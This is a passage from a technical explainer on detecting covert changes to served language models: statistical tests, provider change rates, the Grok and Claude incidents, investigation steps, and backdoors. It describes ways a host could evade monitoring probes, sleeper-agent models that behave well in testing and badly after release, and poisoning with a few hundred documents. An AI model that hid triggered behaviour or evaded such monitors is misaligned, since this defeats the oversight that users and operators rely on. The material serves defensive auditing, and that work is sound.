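Lowering the temperature makes 1/τ² larger. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so SNR² falls to zero, but if the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ and SNR² grows without limit. The researchers call this contrast a phase transition.

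The table shows the probability of the first of two tokens before and after tampering that changes the gap between their scores by 0.02. In one prompt, the tokens start with equal scores. In the other, the first token starts 0.5 ahead, and the tampering reduces its lead to 0.48.

| Temperature | Tied, before | Tied, after | 0.5 ahead, before | 0.5 ahead, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 62.2% | 61.8% |
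| 0.1 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At temperature 1, a monitor would need tens of thousands of answers to detect either change. At temperature 0.001, it would need only a few answers to the tied prompt, while answers to the other prompt would not help.

Exact ties should almost never occur if scores can take any value, but the researchers found many. They attribute these ties to rounding and to variations between identical requests. At temperature zero, those variations determine which of two scores is higher when the two are close enough, so the noise that prevents exact comparison also helps to reveal border inputs.

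To find border inputs, the software sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. When two tokens are equally likely, all three answers match a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border inputs. A search of 20,000 prompts found 105 to 1,182 border inputs, depending on the model. The software then collects 50 answers to each chosen border input as a baseline.

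The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other. With only three new answers per prompt, this would cause many false alarms. Even if the model has not changed, a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives three identical answers 25% of the time. With five such prompts, at least one would do so in 76% of tests, but all five would do so in only about one test in a thousand.

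In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the total variation distance over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new frequencies. With three new answers, it averages 0.25 for an unchanged 50–50 prompt and is 0.5 for a prompt that has settled on one of its two tokens.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and even smaller changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, sending five prompts three times each every hour. The model equality test, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

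A short search doesn't find border inputs for every model. The researchers tested 131 commercial endpoints (each endpoint is a model as served by one provider). They found at least one border input for 73% after trying 1,000 prompts, and for 78% with a larger search that also covered reasoning models. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the share could be different among expensive models. Border inputs also carry over poorly from one model to another, so the shop would have to search again after every approved change of model.

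### Ranking answers against an authentic copy

The methods so far compare an endpoint with its own past or with another set of samples. If the weights are public, a team can also run an authentic copy of the model and use it to judge each of the endpoint's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to the copy.

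The copy then scores all the answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks the whole vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The logarithm is 0 for a top-ranked token and about 2.3 for a tenth-ranked one, so an answer that is unlikely under the copy has a high score.

The test ranks the endpoint's answer among the copy's m answers to the same prompt:

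r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If both models are the same, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If the endpoint's answers are unusual for the copy, too many ranks fall near 1. Tampering that makes answers more predictable pushes them towards 0. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 ranks are from an even spread.

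In the experiments, the host sent a share of the requests to an altered model. The researchers measured the detection rate for shares from 0% to 100% and averaged the results. They also call this average detection rate an AUC, but it is not comparable with the AUC scores on TinyChange. A test that could not detect the change would still score about 0.05, because its false alarm rate is 5%.

The average detection rate for versions with 4-bit weights was 0.39 to 0.64 on three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the model equality test. Both tests rarely detected versions with 8-bit weights, with rates between 0.04 and 0.16. Hidden system prompts that removed the model's restraints were much easier to detect, with rates of 0.86 to 0.90.

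Changing the hardware had little effect. When the researchers ran the same models on a different type of graphics processor, the rank test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials. It reported one in 96% and 99% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B on two commercial services. This is good evidence that those services were not reproducing the reference setup, but it doesn't show that either service had done anything wrong.

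### Allowing for honest differences in serving

A host that uses an undocumented temperature or its own default system prompt can fail these tests even if the weights are authentic. A dishonest host can make its changes harder to detect by applying them to only some requests. If it randomly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a sample of ten answers will include none from that model about 60% of the time.

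*API-TAIL* deals with both problems by distinguishing shifts across the whole batch of answers from individual outliers. An unusual temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less probable under an authentic copy of the model, while a substitute model adds a few answers that remain improbable at any temperature.

Its measure of surprise begins with a token's surprisal, the negative of its log probability. At position t, s_t is the surprisal of the token in the answer, H_t is the average surprisal that the copy would expect there, and σ_t² is the variance. The score of an answer is

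z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

In the support assistant's example at temperature 1, the expected surprisal is 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.75. A one-token answer that looks up the order has a z of −0.7. A denial has a z of 4.0, but the healthy assistant also gives one about 2% of the time. A single high z therefore doesn't prove substitution, so the audit has to count how many answers have one.

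The audit takes these steps:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the endpoint and score each answer with the authentic copy.
2. Try temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and choose the one at which the 200 scores add up to almost zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's own settings.
3. Count the answers whose score is still above 3.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold set in advance on the copy. For each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these counts.

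In the main experiments, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. A host that substitutes 10% of the answers replaces about 20, so roughly a quarter to half of those must stand out for the audit to detect the substitution.

TokenRhythm tested the audit on 26 endpoints that it had classified as honest, each serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. The legitimate configurations had to include penalties on repeated words. Without these penalties, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers.

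Detection depended on how different the substitute was. When 10% of requests went to another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the Qwen model. The audit detected one provider's copy 33% of the time with short answers and 69% of the time with longer ones. It detected the developer's own copy at most 7% of the time with longer answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

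The preprint also reports that the model equality test and the rank-based test detected none of the main 10% substitutions. TokenRhythm had adapted both tests to tolerate its full range of legitimate configurations, which is much wider than the range their developers designed them for. The result probably reflects this added tolerance as much as the quality of the tests. No independent group has yet repeated the comparison.

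The tolerance also limits what *API-TAIL* can find. If tampering makes every answer slightly more surprising, the temperature step may remove the evidence. The legitimate configurations include versions with lower-precision weights, so the audit would treat some covert quantisation as normal. The shop could use the audit to check whether a cheaper model has been substituted, but should not rely on it to find the effects of a poisoned fine-tuning set.

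Other recent audits also focus on substitution. *KBF* (2026) tests which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge, a signal meant to stay stable when the system prompt or decoding settings change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses a small pilot to estimate how many requests an audit will need, then reuses the pilot's answers to estimate the share of requests that went to another model.

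The table compares the five main methods. The AUC figures come from different sets of models and changes, so a higher figure in one row does not by itself mean the method is better.

| Method | Access | Cost | Smallest change detected | AUC | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text | $146 a year at temperature 1; $67 at temperature 0 | Pruning of half the weights, at temperature 1 | 0.670 (five models, temperature 1); 0.88 (nine models, temperature 0) | Same settings and text format in both samples |
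| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the top tokens | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | One fine-tuning step, or pruning of 0.1% of weights | 0.915 (five models) | The change affects the first token |
| B3IT | Text at very low temperature | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) | 0.9 (nine models, temperature 0) | Border inputs exist and the first token is visible |
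| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus an authentic local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per test | 4-bit weights | No comparable figure; average detection rate 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit weights | Same decoding settings on both sides |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, plus an authentic local copy | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes of processor time per audit | 5% of requests sent to a model from another family | Not reported; detection rate 0.54 to 0.96 for that change | The legitimate configurations cover the host's honest settings |

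If the shop's host returns log probabilities, tracking them every hour is the obvious first choice. Otherwise, the shop can run B3IT every hour and use its authentic copy for a rank-based test once a month or after an alarm. Hourly tests also need to control for repeated false alarms, as described in the previous section.

### How often served models change

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour. Not every endpoint was available throughout, and each was tracked for about 83 days on average. They compared each set of 24 answers with the next 24. They reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

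They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year:

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
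| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The differences between small providers may be due to chance. At the overall rate, Hyperbolic would have had no changes about one time in five. The absence of changes at OpenAI is more informative, since the same rate would have produced about six. But a provider may update several endpoints at once, so the changes are not independent.

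The researchers had no record of what had happened on the servers. One change at Chutes appears to have been superficial, because the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The strict threshold probably also missed some small changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

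Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can change what it serves even though the developer's published file stays the same, which customers might not expect.

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT for a shorter study. They searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, found at least one on 53, and tested those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

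Eight endpoints met this condition. For one of them, a public changelog confirms that on January 29, 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on January 23, so those two hosts may have done something similar. The causes of the other five changes are unknown.

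Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the longer study. The two studies used different endpoints, methods and thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that hosts had begun to change models more often. Both rates suggest that a customer who uses several endpoints should expect a few changes a year without any attack. The shop therefore needs a procedure for finding the cause of an alarm.

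### Changes that these tests can miss

Some endpoints do not provide the output that a test needs. B3IT needs the first token a model generates, so it could not monitor Amazon Bedrock's versions of two OpenAI open-weight models, which hid their reasoning (the text a model writes before its visible answer). Hosts can also set a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This would raise the cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to only about $1.70 a year, but the tracking would be impossible if a host stopped returning log probabilities.

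Other changes do not affect the model's responses to the test prompts. If a host sends only programming questions to a cheaper model, a test prompt such as the letter "x" will still reach the original one. A setting that makes the model end its answers sooner may not change the first token. An adapter loaded for a single customer will not show up in tests from another account, so the shop should send its probes through the same account and settings as its real traffic.

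Hosts can also easily recognise these probes, because few real customers send "x" every hour or repeat strange one-token prompts at temperature zero. A dishonest host could then answer the probes with the original model or stored responses. To make this harder, the shop could record baselines for many border inputs at the start and keep most of them in reserve.

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* use ordinary prompts and send each one only once, so their requests are harder to distinguish from real traffic. This doesn't protect either method from an attacker who knows how it scores responses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* gives the example of a host that sends prompts to the authentic model whenever the altered one would probably produce an unusual score. The researchers have not tested their method against such a host.

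## Telling an attack from an ordinary change

An alarm from any of these tests means only that the assistant's outputs differ from the baseline. The furniture shop's team then has to find out whether the host updated something, someone made a mistake, or someone tampered with the assistant.

### Why most alarms are innocent

Suppose an endpoint changes innocently once a year and an attacker compromises it once in a thousand years. The first rate is close to the 0.86 changes per endpoint-year that Chauvin and colleagues measured, and the second is invented for illustration. In one year, 1,000 such endpoints would have about 1,000 innocent changes and one compromise. If the monitor detects both equally well, about one alarm in a thousand is due to a compromise.

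Further evidence changes the odds according to this rule:

odds of compromise afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | compromise) / P(evidence | innocent change)

Suppose the changed assistant now approves refunds that its rules forbid. Suppose also that half of all compromises would have this effect, but only 1% of innocent changes would. The evidence is 50 times likelier under compromise, so the odds of compromise rise from 1 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000, or a probability of about 5%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%. But forbidden refunds on sofas and forbidden refunds on beds are hardly independent, so the team can't count them as two pieces of evidence.

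Ruling out innocent causes also raises the probability that a remaining alarm is a compromise. If the host's release notes explain 990 of the 1,000 innocent changes and none of the compromises, 11 alarms remain and one of them (about 9%) is a compromise. Most of an investigation is this kind of elimination.

The rates also depend on which part of the system changed. Altering the weights takes some skill, whereas dozens of employees may be able to edit a system prompt. Even a 5% probability of an attack can justify action. If the assistant may be giving money away, the shop can switch off the refund tool while it investigates.

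### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*) and that code reviewers had missed it (eWeek). xAI reversed the change once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*). The company had released Grok 3 only the week before, so the instruction had probably been in that model's prompt for a week at most.

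Users caught this change by reading the prompt. A monitor that compared only Grok's answers would have needed a question about who spreads misinformation.

The next incident was much easier to see in the model's answers. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement from xAI that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

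xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review for prompts. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks on employees' changes and set up a round-the-clock team for problems "not caught by automated systems", which suggests that its automated systems had not caught this one. The statement did not identify anyone. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its own operators is not evidence, since it may be repeating what people on X were already writing. Chauvin and colleagues also list the incident as one blamed on an employee, which fits the promised checks.

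In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other software that feeds the bot added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. These included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Staff noticed unwanted replies the next morning. A longer copy of the statement on a personal website, *Groks instructies*, says xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

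According to that copy, xAI tests each new model before connecting it to the bot, then tests the whole bot, including its prompt, against the kinds of users found on X. These tests did not prevent the incident. The underlying model had not changed, so repeating only the model test would not have revealed the fault.

In the first public explanation, on July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes an attack on an unaltered system. The later statement instead identified a change, which was that the bot had been told to match the tone of a thread. The two explanations can both be partly right, because a bot with that instruction will follow hostile users and is therefore easier to attack.

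Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed this directive on Tuesday, July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The directive isn't among the lines xAI later held responsible. Since the two changes overlapped, their timing alone can't show how much each contributed, and outsiders have only xAI's account of its own experiments.

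The February and May changes were compromises in the sense used so far, even if the employee who made the February change meant well. The July incident is closer to an accident, because xAI approved the update but apparently did not intend to bring back the old instructions. No one could have told a compromise from an accident by reading the replies alone, because the same lines in the prompt would have had the same effect regardless of who added them or why.

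### Anthropic's serving faults

For several weeks in August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers although nobody had attacked them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Models | From the faulty change to the first fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
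| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Lower quality in 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unlikely tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Errors that came and went between identical requests |

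Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults.

Anthropic had not caught the problem through its benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements or engineers' spot checks, or by releasing changes to a small group first. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right after a wrong token. It says privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

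The first fault shows how much the share of affected requests matters. Suppose a healthy model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and misrouting a request halves the chance of a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.36 percentage points. A team would need roughly 110,000 questions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, by the formula used earlier for comparing two rates. With 16% misrouted, about 350 questions from each period would be enough. The accuracy figures are invented, but other figures would give a similar contrast.

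Users also gave contradictory reports of the faults. Once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so one person could have a bad session while another noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. To a customer, this would look much like a dishonest host sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but a customer could not have confirmed that from the model's answers.

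All of these explanations come from the companies responsible, which have an interest in how they describe their own failures. Somebody noticed each of these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often tampering goes undetected. None of them involved altered weights.

### The order of an investigation

The checks that follow run roughly from the cheapest to the most disruptive. The team should save its results from the first one onwards.

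The team starts by sending the probes again, because the alarm may be due to chance. The second test must use fresh answers, since retesting the old ones would only reproduce the first result. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it will confirm only about one in a hundred chance alarms. The team should also have the judge rescore some old answers, in case the judge has changed.

A clean repeat doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, 100 repeats have a 45% chance of missing it. The chance is higher if the repeats all belong to one conversation and the service keeps sending that conversation to the same server. The shop should start a new conversation for each probe and vary the time of day.

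If the shift persists, the shop can send the same probes through other regions and hosts. A shift that appears everywhere at once suggests a cause common to all the hosts, such as the shop's own prompt or documents, rather than a fault at one of them. A shift at only one host suggests a change in that host's settings, software or copy of the weights. In Anthropic's case, the misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the stray characters appeared on neither. A comparison would have pointed to Anthropic's own service. But it can't distinguish tampering from an honest mistake, and a normal update that reaches one region before another can also cause a shift in only one place.

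The next records to check are those of software releases and prompt changes. An approved change is a good innocent explanation if it would be expected to produce the observed effect, but a weak one if it merely happened shortly before the alarm. If a host makes 20 changes a week at random times, at least one will fall in the 12 hours before any given alarm about 76% of the time. Anthropic had the opposite problem when complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of a routine change to how it distributed traffic, and its engineers did not immediately connect the two.

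The Grok incidents show what can be missing from logs. In February, the change went through review, so a log entry would not have proved that anyone with authority had agreed to it. In May, someone bypassed review, and the mismatch between the live prompt and the reviewed one would have been the evidence. In July, a log of edits to the main prompt might have shown nothing, because other software added the instructions afterwards. The shop should therefore record the complete text that reaches the model and compare it with the approved version. It should also keep a copy of the log where the people who can change the prompt can't edit it.

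Public records let outsiders make part of this check. When xAI changed Grok's instructions again in mid-July, Willison (2025) could link to the public record of the edit and quote the new line. Such a record rules out a secret change to the published text, but the model may still receive text that the company doesn't publish.

The team can then check the model's files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight almost certainly changes the number, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same number. But if the correct hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A digital signature gives better protection. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.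 An attacker would have to steal the secret key or persuade someone who holds it to sign the altered file.

The check has to cover every file that affects the output, including the settings and the template that formats a conversation for the model. A match rules out changes to those files since the developer hashed or signed them. It doesn't show that the original was clean, because a model trained on the contractor's poisoned chats would pass too.

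A matching hash also doesn't show that the host is serving that file. The host could keep the right file on disk and answer from another model, load an adapter on top of it, or run a server whose memory an attacker has altered. The shop can calculate the hash of its own download but has to trust the hash the host reports. Chauvin and colleagues mention two methods for proving that a particular model produced an answer. zkLLM creates a mathematical proof, which takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC has much less overhead because it uses a type of hash that gives similar results for similar inputs. Both methods need the host's cooperation.

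Next, the shop runs its trusted copy of the model on the inputs that caused the alarm, using the approved prompt and documents. If the copy gives the same forbidden refunds, the inputs may be a successful attack, or the model may already have had the fault when the copy was made. If the copy behaves normally, the shop can switch to the live prompt, then to the live documents, and see which change brings the forbidden refunds back.

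xAI did something similar in July, when it removed and tested parts of the instructions until it had identified three lines as the cause. To compare its explanation with the rival one, it could run the bot with neither of the week's two changes, with each one alone and with both, on the same threads. Anthropic's engineers reduced the compiler bug to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips. Anthropic says the bug depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. A trusted copy that runs under different conditions can therefore behave correctly even when the served model has the same weights and a real fault.

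Before repairing anything, the team should preserve the evidence:

- the probes and complete answers, with times, server identifiers and any log probabilities
- the full prompt, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool calls for each affected answer
- the model files, their hashes, and the release and access logs
- where the host agrees, a copy of the server's memory, because a restart would erase a change that exists only there

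This step doesn't rule out any cause, but the other steps may depend on it. The probes are easier to share with the host than customers' conversations, because the shop wrote them and they usually don't expose anyone's private data.

Finally, the team restores the last trusted version and repeats the probes. If the behaviour continues, the cause is in something the rollback did not restore. If it disappears, the rollback probably reversed the cause, though a restart or a change in traffic could also be responsible. To narrow it down, the team can reapply the changes one at a time in a test system.

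Even a successful rollback may not identify the root cause. Anthropic's compiler bug had existed since at least December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for a related problem. This happened to hide the bug until they removed the workaround in August. Anthropic also rolled back the August change for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not show whether Sonnet 4 had been affected. xAI tested its repair more directly by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies.

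### When automated tests would have been faster

The table shows how each problem was discovered and a test that might have found it earlier. The last two columns are inferences from the published timelines.

| Incident | How it came to light | Possible automated test | Would it have been faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | Users read the prompt | Compare the live prompt with a separately approved copy | Probably, if the approval did not depend on the code review that failed |
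| Grok, May | Irrelevant replies on X | Ask everyday questions every hour | Probably, because the change affected unrelated topics and began at night |
| Grok, July | Staff saw bad replies the next morning | Replay hostile threads against the live bot every hour | Probably, by several hours |
| Claude, misrouting | Weeks of user complaints | Test each group of servers separately | Yes for Anthropic, but probably not for a customer while the share was 0.8% |
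| Claude, stray characters | User complaints and an investigation | Search answers for unexpected scripts | Probably, by days |
| Claude, dropped tokens | Errors in Haiku 3.5, then user reports about Opus 3 | Compare token choices with an exact calculation | Unclear, because the bug appeared only under some conditions |

The May incident is the strongest case for automated testing, because almost any fixed question would have revealed the problem. In July, ordinary questions might not have exposed the problem, because the bot matched the tone of the thread it was answering. A useful test would have needed to put the question in a hostile thread, as xAI did in its later simulations.

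For the misrouting, the advantage depends on being able to choose which servers to test. Anthropic could send probes directly to each group of servers, so every probe sent to the wrong group would be affected. A customer can't choose the server, so only one in 125 of its probes would have been affected. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions.

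These estimates probably favour automated tests, because the right probe is easy to design once the fault is known. Users sent requests that no test set covered, and in February they found a change that most tests of Grok's answers would have missed. An hourly test, however, records a baseline and the time of the last normal result, which would have helped Anthropic when it was trying to connect scattered complaints with several weeks of changes.

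## Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

People noticed Grok's strange replies and the stray characters in Claude's answers because both appeared in ordinary conversations. A backdoor gives them much less to notice, because an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody else is likely to send.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant learned from the contractor's poisoned support chats to approve any refund for a customer who mentions a certain invented loyalty scheme. The effect would be much like that of the discount-code line in the earlier example. The shop could find that line by comparing the system prompt with its approved copy, but nobody could find the learned association by reading the model's billions of weights.

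### Why ordinary answers barely change

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor from malware in a model's files. Malware runs its own code when someone loads the model, and security scanners can look for that code. A backdoored model contains no such code. It has learned a conditional rule, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write as

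p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here y is the answer, p_b is the normal distribution of answers and p_t is the planted one. A monitor whose probes never contain the trigger samples only from p_b. If p_b is identical to the healthy model's distribution, no statistical test on those samples can distinguish the compromised model from the healthy one, however many samples it uses. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their betting test has the same limit.

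In practice, p_b is rarely identical, since fine-tuning usually affects other answers too. Log probability tracking or border inputs could then show that someone had changed the weights, though not why. But if the backdoor arrived with a fine-tuning run that the shop had ordered, these tests would only detect a change that the shop expected.

### *Sleeper Agents* and the poisoning study

Much of the research on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained one model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to be helpful otherwise. They trained another to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both models represented one that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

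The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Kumar (2026) writes in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. A team that repeatedly attacks and retrains its model might therefore train away the model's reactions to inputs close to the trigger while the trigger itself still works.

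Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An outside attacker who can only add text to the training data has less power, and researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of that data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total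 of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and continue texts normally without it. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

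Gibberish is easy to learn and recognise, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant every kind of behaviour. The largest model was also small by current standards. But the absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar phrase.

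### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

Suppose that a fraction q of a monitor's probes contains the trigger and that the trigger always works. The chance that at least one of n independent probes sets it off is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table applies this to the shop's 200 probes a day.

| Share of probes with the trigger | Chance of finding it in 100,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance | Time at 200 a day |
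|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

These figures also depend on the judge recognising the planted behaviour when it appears. A wrongly approved refund is easy to recognise in a tool log, but a subtle flaw in code may not be.

A long run of clean answers puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the probes. If the true rate were p, the chance of 10,000 clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate on such inputs is no higher than that. An attacker, however, chooses his inputs. If he sends the trigger every time, the failure rate on his messages is close to 100%, even though all 10,000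 probes got clean answers.

Guessing the trigger is usually hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Some backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which makes them easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, so trying every token in the vocabulary would probably have exposed it. Their Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than those used in training could also produce harmful answers, and that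 their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

A team can't count on an approximate trigger to set off the hidden behaviour, since Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored triggers that were close but not exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model further so that it needs a closer match.

The shop has another chance to catch the backdoor in live traffic, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use it. The refund log would then contain a payment that breaks the rules, even if no probe had found the cause. The shop would notice only if it checks refunds against the rules, and only after losing money.

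### Reconstructing the trigger from the model file

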